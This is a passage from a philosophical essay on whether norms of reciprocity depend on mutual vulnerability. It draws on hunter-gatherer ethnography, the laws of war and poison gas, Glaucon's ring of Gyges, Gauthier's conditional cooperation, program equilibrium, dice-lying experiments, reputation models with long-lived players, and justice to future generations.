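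Players in Abbink's experiment could become safe by winning an arms race, whereas the rules of a dictator game protect the dictator from the start. Striking an opponent who is about to overtake you may feel more like self-defence than keeping $10 from a stranger does. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how fear affects near equals than of how people treat those who could never threaten them.

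### Weapons and equality among hunter-gatherers

The claim that norms of reciprocity arose among people who could harm one another needs evidence from societies without governments. The anthropologist James Woodburn provided some in *Egalitarian Societies* (1982). He compared six groups of hunter-gatherers, including the Hadza of Tanzania, with whom he had lived, and the !Kung of southern Africa. These people eat most of their food soon after they get it and have no leaders who can give orders.

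Woodburn thought that weapons helped keep the Hadza equal. Any Hadza man can make a bow and poisoned arrows that will kill a large animal or a man. A man could do little to protect himself from an enemy who shot him while he slept in camp or ambushed him while he hunted alone, so anyone who tried to dominate the others would be taking a serious risk. This is very close to Hobbes's argument that the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot, except that Woodburn was describing people who had lived this way for a long time without a war of all against all.

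People can also leave. Hadza camps change members often, and someone who dislikes a neighbour can move to another camp. A bully would soon lose his victims, just as a cleaner fish loses a parrotfish it bites.

Christopher Boehm, another anthropologist, collected reports of how small societies deal with members who try to take charge. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), he argued that these societies deliberately keep their members equal. The others begin by criticising or laughing at a man who tries to dominate them. If that doesn't work, they may ignore his orders, move away, drive him out or, in extreme cases, kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers together dominate anyone who wants to lead them.

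Boehm often cited an execution that Richard Lee recorded among the !Kung. A man named /Twi had killed several people when the community ambushed and fatally wounded him in daylight. The men shot him with poisoned arrows as he lay dying, and after his death both men and women stabbed the body with spears, so that everyone shared the responsibility. This also made revenge harder, since his relatives could hardly take it on the whole camp. Collective punishment is one answer to the labourers' dilemma, in which each hopes somebody else will take the risk of punishing the rich farmer.

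Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm built a history on this evidence in *Zoon Politikon* (2015). They suppose that our distant ancestors lived somewhat like chimpanzees, with the strongest males taking the best food and most of the matings. Once people hunted with stones and spears, a strong man was almost as easy to kill as a weak one, so groups began to follow those who could persuade them. Much later, farming allowed some men to store wealth and pay others to fight for them, and hierarchy returned.

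The account fits recent hunter-gatherers well, but direct evidence for its earlier stages is thin. The oldest known wooden spear, from Clacton in England, is about 400,000 years old, and nobody knows how the people who made it chose their leaders. Chimpanzees are also a problem for the argument about weapons. In 1980, at a zoo in Arnhem, in the Netherlands, two males attacked the dominant male at night and wounded him so badly that he died. Chimpanzees can evidently kill a dominant male without weapons, by joining forces while he is off guard, but they still have dominant males. Gintis and his co-authors can reply that weapons made such attacks much easier. That is plausible, but the argument then depends on how easy an attack has to be before the strong start to behave differently.

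Other critics doubt that early people were as equal as the Hadza. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki (2022) argue in *Human Social Organization During the Late Pleistocene* that recent nomadic groups are a poor guide to early societies, because farmers had pushed many of them off the best land. Hunter-gatherers on rich coasts and rivers, such as those of the Pacific Northwest, had nobles and slaves, and similar societies may have existed for a very long time. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), David Graeber and David Wengrow point to Ice Age graves such as those at Sungir in Russia, where people buried two children with thousands of ivory beads about 34,000 years ago, though the children are very unlikely to have been a threat to anyone.

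The evidence about weapons also fits equality between men better than it fits women's position. Hadza women do not usually own bows, yet ethnographers describe them as fairly independent. They gather much of the food and can leave their husbands, so their ability to withdraw help may protect them more than any ability to kill.

Woodburn himself raised probably the most serious difficulty for the origin claim. In a later essay, *Sharing Is Not a Form of Exchange* (1998), he denied that the Hadza practise reciprocity when they divide a large animal. The hunter must share the meat, and those who eat it owe him nothing. Some men rarely kill anything large and still get their share for life. If he is right, mutual vulnerability helped produce a norm of equal sharing, which is closer to the positive form of the golden rule than to returning benefit for benefit. The origin claim could still be true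 of other norms, such as not stealing another man's wife, but meat sharing among hunter-gatherers is not good evidence for it.

### Restraint in war

War is a harder test, because the parties are trying to hurt each other and often no court has power over either. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), the political scientist James Morrow scored how well each side in the twentieth century's wars followed the rules on matters such as prisoners, civilians, poison gas and the bombing of cities.

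States were much more likely to obey a rule if their enemy did. This was most true when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, which suggests that treaties help by clarifying what each side can expect and what counts as a breach. Democracies that had ratified a treaty tended to comply with it better than other states. Reciprocity worked less well where individual soldiers could break a rule without orders, because the other side cannot easily tell whether a violation was policy or a soldier's own crime, and retaliating for crimes that nobody ordered does little to prevent them.

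The main problem with these figures is that two enemies are fighting the same war. If both are desperate, both may kill prisoners for that reason, and their conduct would match without either responding to the other. Morrow's finding about treaties is harder to explain this way, though states that ratify the same treaty may also have other things in common.

In the Second World War, fewer than one in twenty of the British and American soldiers captured by Germany died as prisoners, but more than half of the Soviet ones did. Over three million Soviet prisoners died, mostly from hunger, disease, cold and shooting. Britain and the United States held many German prisoners whom they could have mistreated in return. The Soviet Union held few in 1941, when the worst of the dying began. It also had not ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners, so the convention did not bind Germany in its treatment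 of Soviet prisoners, though customary law still required humane treatment. This contrast fits the claim that fear of retaliation motivates restraint. But the Soviet Union soon held large numbers of Germans, and Germany still treated Soviet prisoners far worse than British and American ones. The German leadership regarded Slavs as inferior and had planned for millions of them to starve. Fear of retaliation can restrain a government only if it cares more about what happens to its own people than about destroying the others.

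### Poison gas

In the First World War both sides used poison gas on a large scale. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war, and Italy ratified the ban in 1928. Seven years later Italy invaded Ethiopia, which had no gas of its own and hardly any aircraft, and Italian planes dropped and sprayed mustard gas on soldiers and villagers. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas many times from 1937 in its war against China, which also could not retaliate in kind.

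Germany and Britain both had large stocks of poison gas throughout the Second World War, and neither used it against the other's forces. Germany also had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too. In 1942 Winston Churchill warned that Britain would use gas on German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union, and Franklin Roosevelt gave Japan a similar warning about China. Japanese troops went on using gas in China after the warning, but they never used it on any scale against American forces.

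Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), thinks the simplest reading, that armies used gas on those who could not retaliate and refrained where the enemy could, leaves out too much. Britain and Germany were just as able to retaliate for the bombing of cities, yet both bombed cities. The ability to retaliate therefore cannot by itself explain why deterrence worked for gas and failed for high explosives. Price traces the difference to a belief that gas was an illegitimate weapon. The great powers agreed at The Hague in 1899 to ban shells that spread asphyxiating gas, before any of them had used such shells in war. Once people saw gas as different from other weapons, using it meant crossing a line that everyone would notice.

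Price also explains the use of gas in Ethiopia, arguing that Europeans thought of the ban as a rule among civilised nations and did not count Ethiopians among them. This may well be right, but it makes the two explanations hard to tell apart, because the peoples Europeans called uncivilised were usually those who could not hit back. If the motive claim is true, we would expect roughly this kind of taboo, one that lapses for the weak. Italy had almost nothing to fear, but its officials still felt they needed an excuse. They eventually appealed to reciprocity, defending the gas as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities against prisoners.

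In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro offered a third explanation, that armies neglected gas because it did not fit how they had planned and trained to fight. An officer who dislikes a weapon and has too few masks for his own men will find reasons not to use it first, whether or not he thinks it is wrong.

The best case for Price is the American war against Japan. By 1945 Japan could do little to retaliate against the United States with gas, and American planners considered using it on Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels. Gas might have saved American lives on the islands. But Roosevelt had promised in 1943 not to use it first, and the United States never used it. The restraint was genuine but covered only gas. In 1945 American bombers also burned much of Tokyo and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs. Fear of retaliation does not explain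 why a country would hold back the less destructive weapon and use the others.

Germany observed the taboo against poison gas on the battlefield while using gas to murder people in its custody. From 1939 it killed disabled patients with carbon monoxide, and it later killed millions of Jews, many of them in purpose-built camps with carbon monoxide or the pesticide Zyklon B. The victims had no army or state that could retaliate for them. Their helplessness made the killing possible but does not explain why anyone wanted to do it, since most governments have had people at their mercy without trying to exterminate them.

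## When one party cannot be deceived or caught deceiving

The Ethiopians knew who had gassed them but had no gas to retaliate with. A party can also escape retaliation because nobody finds out what it did. That advantage is easy to confuse with the advantage of being impossible to fool.

Suppose the people at a horse fair have a norm against lying about the horses they sell, and one woman can see through every lie. She would lose little if the norm collapsed, since no dealer could pass off a lame horse on her. She might even profit, because other buyers would offer less for every horse and she could buy the sound ones cheaply. But her own lies are as easy to spot as anyone's, so she still has a selfish reason to be honest when she sells.

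A man at the same fair has a face that nobody can read, and his buyers always live too far away to complain. He risks nothing by lying, but he would not want the norm of honesty to disappear. It protects him when he buys, and people believe his lies only because most dealers tell the truth. He therefore has a selfish reason to want others to be honest but none to be honest himself. Someone with both his face and her eye would have no selfish reason to be honest and very little reason to want honesty from others.

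### The ring of Gyges

In *The Republic*, Plato has his brother Glaucon tell the best-known story about a man whom nobody can catch. Gyges, a shepherd serving the king of Lydia, climbs into a chasm opened by an earthquake and finds a gold ring on a corpse. He becomes invisible when he turns the ring's setting towards his palm. He gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

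Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man. He argues that both men would soon be stealing, killing and sleeping with whomever they liked. If one of them held back, other people would privately think him an idiot, though they would praise him in public because they fear becoming victims themselves.

The story illustrates a theory of justice that Glaucon has just set out. According to this theory, people think it good to commit injustice and bad to suffer it, but the harm of suffering it outweighs the benefit of committing it. People who cannot wrong others without being wronged themselves therefore agree not to wrong each other. Anyone who could do wrong and escape the consequences would be mad to accept the agreement. The theory combines the origin claim and the motive claim, decades before Epicurus described justice as a pact.

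Glaucon does not believe the theory himself and wants Socrates to refute it. Socrates eventually answers that injustice is a disorder of the soul, so it ruins a man's life even if nobody finds out. If he is right, the motive claim is false, because injustice harms the unjust man without anyone having to punish him. But the answer depends on an account of the soul that a contented thief would not recognise in himself.

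The ring leaves the shepherd as easy to kill as before. He still has to sleep, and a guard could hit him with a sword even while he is invisible. He is safe only because nobody can connect him with what he does. Hobbes warns the Fool that a known cheat loses his allies, but this doesn't apply to the shepherd, except with the queen, an ally who knows what he did and could ruin him by telling others. Once he is king and has an army, he hardly needs the ring, because the people who find him out can do little about it.

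### A disposition that others can partly read

People cannot become invisible, and most lie imperfectly. Gauthier, whose theory of justice leaves out those with nothing to contribute, thought this gives even a selfish person a reason to be trustworthy. In his lecture *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) makes this argument about someone who will face a prisoner's dilemma only once in her life. She cannot earn a reputation from it, and nobody can punish her later.

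An egoist in this position always defects. A conditional cooperator defects against people she expects to defect, but cooperates with those she expects to cooperate, even though she could gain more by cheating them. If other people can tell what sort of person she is, this disposition gets her opportunities that an egoist never has, because they would not be willing to cooperate with an egoist. Gauthier concludes that a selfish person who could choose her own disposition would choose this one, and would then no longer be an egoist.

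Gauthier admits that his argument works only if cooperators can recognise one another and identify defectors reasonably well, which he calls "an empirical matter". In *Morals by Agreement* he calculates how well they must do so. He scales the payoffs so that exploiting a cooperator yields 1 and being exploited yields 0. Mutual cooperation yields u'', and mutual defection yields a smaller payoff, u'.

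Strangers meet once, in pairs, and a share r of them are conditional cooperators. When two cooperators meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a cooperator meets a defector, she mistakes him for a cooperator and is exploited with probability q. In all other cases both defect, and each gets a payoff of u'.

Compared with getting u' every time, a cooperator therefore gains u'' − u' whenever she and another cooperator recognise each other, and loses u' whenever a defector fools her and leaves her with 0. On average she gets

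u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'.

A defector gains 1 − u' whenever he fools a cooperator, so on average he gets

u' + rq(1 − u').

Cooperators do better if their average is higher. Taking u' from both sides and dividing by rq(u'' − u') gives

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')].

The left side measures how well people read one another. The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects what cooperators lose to defectors, and it grows as cooperators become rarer.

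If u'' is 2/3, u' is 1/3 and half the population cooperates, the right side is 2 + 1, so p must be more than three times q. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, cooperators average 0.43 and defectors 0.40. If q rises to 0.3, cooperators fall to 0.42 and defectors rise to 0.43. The required ratio is about 2.1 when nine people in ten cooperate, 11 when one in ten does, and 101 when one in a hundred does, so cooperators must be extremely good judges of character when they are rare.

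Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument applies only to one rational person joining a population of others who simply follow rules. The formula does treat r as fixed. If everyone were choosing a disposition at once, r would depend on their choices, and each person would have to guess it before knowing whether cooperating would be beneficial. The first person to cooperate in a population of egoists gains nothing, so such a population can be as stable as one of cooperators.

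The formula also depends on people being able to refuse to deal with a defector once they recognise him. A householder who never pays for the street lamps can still walk home by their light even if all his neighbours know what he is like, so his inability to hide his character does him no harm beyond embarrassment.

### An agent that nobody can read

If nobody can tell cooperators from defectors, a cooperator who trusts four strangers in ten will also trust four defectors in ten, so q is 0.4. Two cooperators will trust each other at most four times in ten, so p can't exceed q and the ratio p/q can't exceed 1. Exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one, so the right side of Gauthier's condition is always greater than 1, and the condition fails however many cooperators there are.

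Suppose everyone is partly readable except for one newcomer, and she can read all of them perfectly. No defector can fool her, so she avoids the losses in the second term of the formula. With the same payoffs as before, she would do better as a cooperator if people were more than twice as likely to trust her when she was trustworthy as when she was not. This threshold is lower than the ratio of 3 that ordinary cooperators have to meet, and it doesn't depend on how many cooperators there are. Being impossible to fool gives her more reason to be trustworthy, provided that others can read her.

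If others can't tell whether a person will cooperate or cheat, they are equally likely to trust her either way. She then gets 2/3 by cooperating with someone who trusts her and 1 by cheating him. Gauthier accepts that a selfish person may sometimes do best by only pretending to be a cooperator, but replies that others may see through the pretence, or that the strain of keeping it up may be too great. An agent that could lie perfectly and without effort would have neither problem.

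People who know that they can't read a newcomer, and who think she is selfish, have good reason not to trust her at all. She then gets 1/3 from each meeting, instead of the 2/3 she could have had if they had been able to see that she was trustworthy. A ring of invisibility is most useful while nobody knows it exists. Once people know, its owner may want to give it up, or to leave a deposit that a third party will hand over if she cheats.

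A selfish agent whose intentions nobody can read may still have a reason to let others inspect it, but only if it needs their consent. If it can take what it wants without their consent, it loses nothing when they distrust it.

### Reading the other side's decision procedure

Judging character involves a good deal of guesswork. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz asked what would happen if each party could read exactly how the other would decide. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a model in which two people who will play the prisoner's dilemma once each give a computer a program that chooses for them. A program's instructions are written as text, so each program can compare the other's text with its own.

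Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the two programs' texts are identical and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and with the payoffs used above, each player gets 2/3. If one player submits any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1/3. Neither can gain by changing programs, so the pair is an equilibrium, and the players cooperate although they will never meet again. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) trace the idea to a 1988 paper by Howard.

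Neither player has to trust the other's character. In Gauthier's terms, p is 1 and q is 0. But both have to trust the computer to run the programs they read. A player who could show one program and secretly run another would be like the horse dealer with the unreadable face.

Comparing texts also fails over trivial differences. If one player adds a blank space, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle". They study programs that run the other player's program to see what it does, so that two programs that behave alike get the same treatment. However, two such programs may run each other for ever. One solution is a program that cooperates outright one time in twenty and otherwise copies whatever the other program does when run. The chain of simulations then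 eventually ends, and a program that always defects gets only about 0.37 against it, compared with 2/3 from cooperating.

People sometimes do something similar without computers. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of legal contracts, in which each side binds itself on condition that the other does, and shops that promise to match any competitor's price. A rival that expects its price cut to be matched has less to gain by making one. Both shops can then charge high prices, at the expense of their customers, who are not part of the arrangement.

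Tennenholtz also proves a counterpart of the folk theorem for players who meet only once. Programs can sustain exactly those feasible outcomes that give every player at least the worst payoff the others can force on him.

The players must still be able to affect one another. Suppose a woman upstream can open a sluice once, which would lose her 2 sacks of grain but save a crop worth 6 sacks to a man downstream. Nothing he does affects her. She can guarantee herself 0 by leaving the sluice shut, and opening it would put her at −2, so she leaves it shut in every program equilibrium. The man can read her program, but that only lets him predict that she won't open the sluice.

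If he can pay her 3 sacks of grain to open the sluice, they can reach a deal in which each program acts only if the other does. She ends up 1 sack better off and he ends up 3 better off. The deal fails if she can read his program but he can't read hers, because he can't make his payment depend on what she will do. She would take the grain and keep the sluice shut, so if he is sensible he offers nothing, and she misses out on the sack she would have gained.

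### Lies that nobody can prove

Economists have tested a modest version of Glaucon's prediction about what people would do if they could get away with anything. A person rolls a die where no one else can see it, reports the number and receives more money for a higher number. Nobody can prove that any one report is false, but if half of a large group report a six, some of them must have lied.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, covering more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. It put the results on a scale where 0 is the average report expected from a completely honest group and 1 is the report if everyone claimed the highest payment. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment with a maximum payment of $1, they took home 62 cents, compared with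 about 50 cents if everyone had been honest and $1 if everyone had claimed the maximum.

The most that people could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and Abeler and colleagues found that an extra dollar hardly changed what they reported. Those who reported repeatedly, in some cases up to 50 times, claimed less than others, so people were evidently not honest just because they were slow to notice that they could cheat. In nearly a dozen studies, the money came from another participant rather than from the experimenters, and people behaved very similarly.

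The average does not show how many people lied. A quarter of them might have claimed the maximum while the rest told the truth, or many might have lied a little. People reported fives on a six-sided die more often than chance would produce, even though a six paid more, so at least some of them lied a little.

A liar who claims a five seems to care how the claim looks. Abeler and colleagues tested this in experiments with more than 1,600 people. In one, participants drew from an urn that gave either a high or a low payment. When the chance of honestly drawing the high payment rose from 10% to 60%, making a high claim less suspicious, the share who falsely claimed it rose by almost 30 percentage points. In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could later see which reports were false, though not who had made them. People lied less than when nobody could check. The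 researchers conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

Gyges could have lied as much as he liked and still satisfied the wish to appear honest, because nobody suspected him. So the wish to be honest would have to restrain him, and the experiments offer only indirect evidence of how strong that wish is on its own. The stakes in them were also much smaller than a kingdom. But the results do count against Glaucon's claim that a just man with the ring would behave exactly like an unjust one, since people passed up easy money when no one could prove what they had done.

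These findings also fit Gauthier's suggestion that honesty may be hard to give up once a person has adopted it as the best policy. The people in these studies had spent their lives among others who could often tell when they were lying. If they learned honesty that way, it evidently lasted in a setting where they no longer needed it. An agent whose lies nobody could ever detect would not have had that training and might never have formed the habit.

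## When one party outlives the others

Even a cheat everyone can identify may escape retaliation if he cheats at the end of a relationship. Someone who breaks a promise on the day he leaves the country, or to a partner who will be dead tomorrow, has nothing to fear from that partner.

### The last round

Suppose the two farmers who help each other with the harvest know they have exactly ten harvests left together, because one of them has sold his land and will move away after the tenth. In the tenth year, neither can reward or punish the other afterwards, so if both are selfish, neither will help. They can foresee this in the ninth year, and since helping then won't secure help in the tenth, neither will help in the ninth year either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth year, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

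The argument holds even though only one of the farmers is leaving. The other may farm for forty more years, but he too has a last harvest with this neighbour. An immortal party would likewise have a last round with every mortal it dealt with. The argument fails if neither side knows when the end will come, because they then have no known final year to reason back from. The chance of another harvest becomes part of the discount factor.

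Backward induction can give strange results. In an example by the economist Reinhard Selten, a chain store faces a series of local rivals, each deciding whether to open a shop in its own town. A price war would hurt both sides, but the chain might fight early rivals to deter later ones. If everyone knows which town is last, backward induction implies that the chain never fights and every rival enters. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, asks what the 101st rival should do after watching the chain fight the first hundred. By backward induction, the rival should still enter, even though the same reasoning wrongly predicted that the chain would not fight any of the first hundred.

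In 1982 the economists Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed that a little doubt changes the result. Suppose each farmer thinks there is a small chance that the other always helps if he was helped the year before and refuses if he wasn't. A selfish farmer then has a reason to act the same way, because cheating early would reveal that he is selfish and lose him years of help. Wolitzky explains that the two cooperate until the last few rounds.

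Cheating at the end can still spread. *Indirect Reciprocity, Golden Opportunities for Defection* (2013) describes a model in which some people cooperate except on rare occasions when cheating is safe. They do better than those who always return cooperation, so they multiply. This creates more safe occasions to cheat, until cooperation may collapse altogether. Cooperation survives if children inherit their parents' reputation, because a family's dealings continue after any one member's last round, and people are wary of a successful cheat's children.

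### A long-lived party and a series of strangers

The farmer who stays will have new neighbours. If they will hear how he treated the neighbour who is leaving, he has a selfish reason to behave well to the end, while the departing neighbour has none. The party with the longer future can therefore be more trustworthy.

*Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) analyses one long-lived player who meets a series of others once each. It matters who acts first, because later players can punish the long-lived player for cheating, while a short-lived player can be punished only during the single encounter. An example would be a ferryman who never dies and travellers who each cross the river once. If a traveller has to pay before boarding, he pays, since otherwise he stays on the bank. The ferryman then rows him across, because later travellers would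 not pay a man who had kept a fare and refused to row. But if the fare is due on the far bank, the traveller can walk off without paying, so the ferryman won't take him.

This shows only that cooperation is possible. Travellers might instead believe that the ferryman is a thief, never pay him, and so never find out otherwise. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, prove a stronger result, again by adding a little doubt.

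Suppose an innkeeper who never dies makes a stew every evening, before his one guest decides whether to order it. Good meat costs him a coin more than scraps, and a guest who orders pays three coins. Guests stay one night and can't tell what is in the stew until they eat it. The villagers eat what is left over and truthfully tell the next guest what it was like.

The guest on the first night assigns a probability of μ = 0.01 that the innkeeper is an honest man who always uses good meat. Guests order only if they think the chance of a good stew is at least q = 0.5. Suppose the innkeeper uses good meat every night, whatever his reasons, and let P be the probability that tonight's guest assigned to a good stew. When the next guest hears that the stew was good, they use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, to raise the probability that the innkeeper is honest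 from μ to μ/P. On any night when the guest refuses to order, P is below 0.5, so the probability more than doubles.

Starting from 0.01, six such nights bring it above 0.64. A seventh would bring it above 1, which is impossible, so guests can refuse at most six times, though not necessarily on the first six nights. In general, n refusals require μ/qⁿ to be no more than 1, which gives

n ≤ ln μ / ln q.

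With these numbers the right side is about 6.6. If guests initially gave him only a one-in-a-million chance of being honest, they could refuse at most 19 times. The bound depends more on how demanding they are. If they insisted on a 90% chance of a good stew, and μ were 0.01 again, they could refuse up to 43 times.

If the innkeeper uses good meat every night, he loses one coin each night the guest refuses and earns two every other night. Even if all six refusals come at the start, he averages about 1.8 coins a night with a discount factor of 0.99, so he can count on at least that much. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average falls to about 0.6. Fudenberg and Levine prove that as a long-lived party becomes more patient, the least it can expect approaches what it would get if it could publicly commit to the conduct it most wants to be known for.

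### When a long future is not enough

Later partners have to learn about earlier conduct, but a party that nobody trusts may get no chance to show that it deserves trust. If the innkeeper cooked only to order, a guest who ate his own bread would leave with no evidence of what the stew would have been like. Fudenberg and Levine therefore modify their result for cases where honest and dishonest plans can look the same from outside.

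Later partners must also have something that the long-lived party wants and cannot simply take. The innkeeper wants their custom, so he wants them to expect good stew. But a long future can also make a reputation for aggression or cruelty more valuable. The chain store wants rivals to expect a price war so that they stay away, and the same theorem supports its reputation for fighting. The Athenian envoys at Melos reasoned similarly when they worried that their subjects would mistake mercy for weakness.

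Even a reputation for honesty may not last if partners see conduct only imperfectly. Good meat sometimes makes a bad stew, so a trusted innkeeper can use scraps now and then and let guests blame bad luck. Wolitzky reports a theorem by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson that a selfish party's reputation eventually disappears under fairly general conditions of this kind. The innkeeper can still do well on average, because the early years count most for him, but guests who arrive centuries later may get scraps. In a related model by Liu and Skrzypacz, partners can see only recent conduct. Trust builds slowly after each betrayal, and the long-lived party cheats again once the record looks clean.

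The party that outlives everyone else may also control the records. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) studies a patient player who can erase his own records. In that model, the longer a player is expected to live, the worse others think of him if his record is short, and the longer he takes to build a reputation. Someone who has been in business for three hundred years but can show only two years of accounts has probably destroyed the rest.

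The innkeeper's guests are also unusually easy to convince, because each cares only about that night's stew. Villagers deciding whether to give him control of their only well would have to predict how he will behave once he has it. He may be fair by habit, or he may be planning to charge whatever he likes once they hand it over. He would have acted the same way so far in either case, so a longer record of fairness does not settle the question. Wolitzky shows that Fudenberg and Levine's result generally fails for this reason when the other side also has a long future, even if the party building the reputation is much more patient. It can hold in special cases, such as when random mistakes occasionally reveal how a party would behave in situations it has not planned for.

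### Groups whose members all die

Villages, firms and monasteries get useful work out of people who will all eventually leave or die. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argued that they can do this because their members' careers overlap. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a version of the folk theorem for such groups, showing that if lives and overlaps are long enough, the group can come close to any arrangement that benefits all its members.

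Arrhenius (1999), in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*, simplifies a model by the philosopher Joseph Heath into a numerical example. Four people of different generations share a cornfield. Every twenty years the oldest dies and a new person joins, so each person belongs to the group for four periods. If x of them work, each worker gets 2x units and each idle person gets 2x + 3. Under the group's rule, everyone except the oldest works, and if anyone younger is idle, nobody ever works again.

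Each worker then gets 6 units a period and the oldest member gets 9, so a lifetime is worth 27. Someone who is idle in his first period gets 7, then 3 in each of the other three, for a total of 16. The group can't punish a person in his last period, so the rule lets him rest. Members with the most periods left are the easiest to motivate, which fits Cremer's finding that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest jobs.

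If a fifth member who never dies joins the group, four people work and get 8 each, while the oldest mortal, who rests, gets 11. The immortal could gain 1 unit by being idle once but would lose 5 in every later period, so it has good reason to keep working. Because it never reaches a last period, it never gets to rest. As long as it needs the others' work, its long life makes it easier to hold to the rule.

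The immortal has the advantage in a quarrel over terms, however. A strike that lasts one period takes up a quarter of a mortal's life and a negligible part of the immortal's. The immortal can wait for the people who remember the old terms to die, then offer the newcomers worse ones. If corn can be stored, the immortal can also save a little from each harvest until it no longer needs anyone else to work. The others can then no longer punish it by refusing to work.

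A member who doesn't die can also help the others. It might promise a man in his last period that it will feed his children if he keeps working. He can't enforce the promise after his death, but younger members will see whether it keeps its word before they rely on the same promise. If he cares about his children, he has a reason to work to the end.

### Justice to people not yet born

Neighbouring generations in the cornfield can reward and punish one another. People born two centuries from now can do nothing to anyone alive today, although people today can use up their oil or change their climate. *Future Generations* (2009) repeats a joke by the English essayist Joseph Addison about an old college fellow who complained that he was always doing something for posterity and would like to see posterity do something for him.

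Brian Barry saw that this was a serious problem for Hume's conditions of justice. Brandstedt (2015), in *The Circumstances of Intergenerational Justice*, quotes Barry's 1978 remark that "time's arrow" guarantees inequality between us and our successors, because we can affect them and they cannot affect us. If justice requires rough equality, people alive today have no duties of justice to later generations. Hume's conditions also include moderate scarcity, and nobody can be sure that it will last.

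Barry rejected the condition, partly because it would also imply that the Sioux chief Red Cloud was mistaken to ask white Americans for justice. This is the vulnerability objection again, but future people are a more extreme case because they can't fight or bargain with us, as the Sioux could with white Americans, or even complain to us directly, as Hume's weak creatures could to their masters.

Gauthier replied that generations overlap, and that people who never meet can still be linked by a chain of people who do. This is a form of indirect reciprocity, in which the person who receives a benefit is not the one who returns it. In Arrhenius's example, you want your daughter to look after you when you are old. She will one day want the same from her unborn nephew, who will do it only if he has £10,000. She therefore refuses to spend her money on your care unless you set £10,000 aside for him.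 This gives the nephew some leverage over you, even though you may die before he is born.

Heath tried to make the argument precise by using the last-round problem to argue for protecting posterity. Suppose the first group in the cornfield can use a fertiliser that gives them a large harvest but ruins the soil from the fifth period on. There would be no work to share in the fifth period, so people in the fourth would not have to fear punishment and would have no reason to work. The same would then be true in the third, second and first periods. By ruining the field for people much later, the first group would also end cooperation in their own period.

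Arrhenius objects that this protects people only from permanent ruin. Suppose the soil is useless in the fifth period but recovers in the sixth. Young people in the fourth period still want to cooperate later, so they will not wreck the arrangement to punish a group whose members are mostly dead. On Arrhenius's figures, each of the four people who use the fertiliser gains between 1 and 3 units over their lives, and each of the next four loses between 3 and 5. A later group could then do the same. The first group could also leave the field permanently so poor that cooperation was barely worthwhile, and their successors would still have to work. Heath's argument also relies on backward induction, which Arrhenius distrusts for much the same reason that the chain store example seems odd.

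Indirect reciprocity can also mean repaying a debt to someone other than the lender. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice* argues that people now have responsibilities to future generations because they are indebted to earlier ones, so that A gives to B and B gives "back" to C. This argument can support a duty to people whom nobody alive will meet, but it gives a selfish person no new motive to fulfill that duty, since neither the dead nor the unborn can collect repayment. A generation that inherited a ruined field also seems to owe little under this argument, although its successors may need help the most.

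Rawls eventually proposed that people should save at a rate they would want all earlier generations to have followed. This principle comes close to the golden rule and doesn't depend on a threat of retaliation. It also takes little imagination to apply, since everyone alive has already lived with the results of earlier generations' decisions.

### Leaving something for the next group

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, tested how people treat successors who cannot respond. They put participants in groups of five, called generations. The first generation had a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50, the pool refilled for the next generation. If it took more, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another. A purely selfish person would take the full 20 units.

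Of those who decided individually, 68% took 10 units or fewer, giving up at least half of what they could have had for people who could do nothing in return. Even so, of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation, only four had refilled. Two were left by the third generation and none by the fourth.

A few greedy people were enough to cause this. If four members take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, they take 60 in total, which empties the pool. With 68% of people restrained, the chance that all five members of a random group are restrained is only about 15%.

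In another 20 games, each member voted on how much everyone should take, and all five received the median vote. Every pool survived in every generation. Three restrained members could now overrule two greedy ones, and with 68% of people restrained, a random group of five contains at least three restrained members about 81% of the time. The share of people who showed restraint, by choosing 10 units or fewer, also rose to 88% when they voted, which raises that chance to about 99%. Hauser and colleagues suggest that some people are willing to sacrifice for the future but don't do so if they fear that others will take everything anyway.

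Voting still worked fairly well when the researchers made restraint harder. Each 10-point fall in the chance of another generation lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 5 percentage points. Reducing the amount the group could safely take by 10 units lowered it by about 15 points. But most of the benefit disappeared when the vote bound only three members and the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on participants' choices, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound all five members, and 1.5% did when it bound three.

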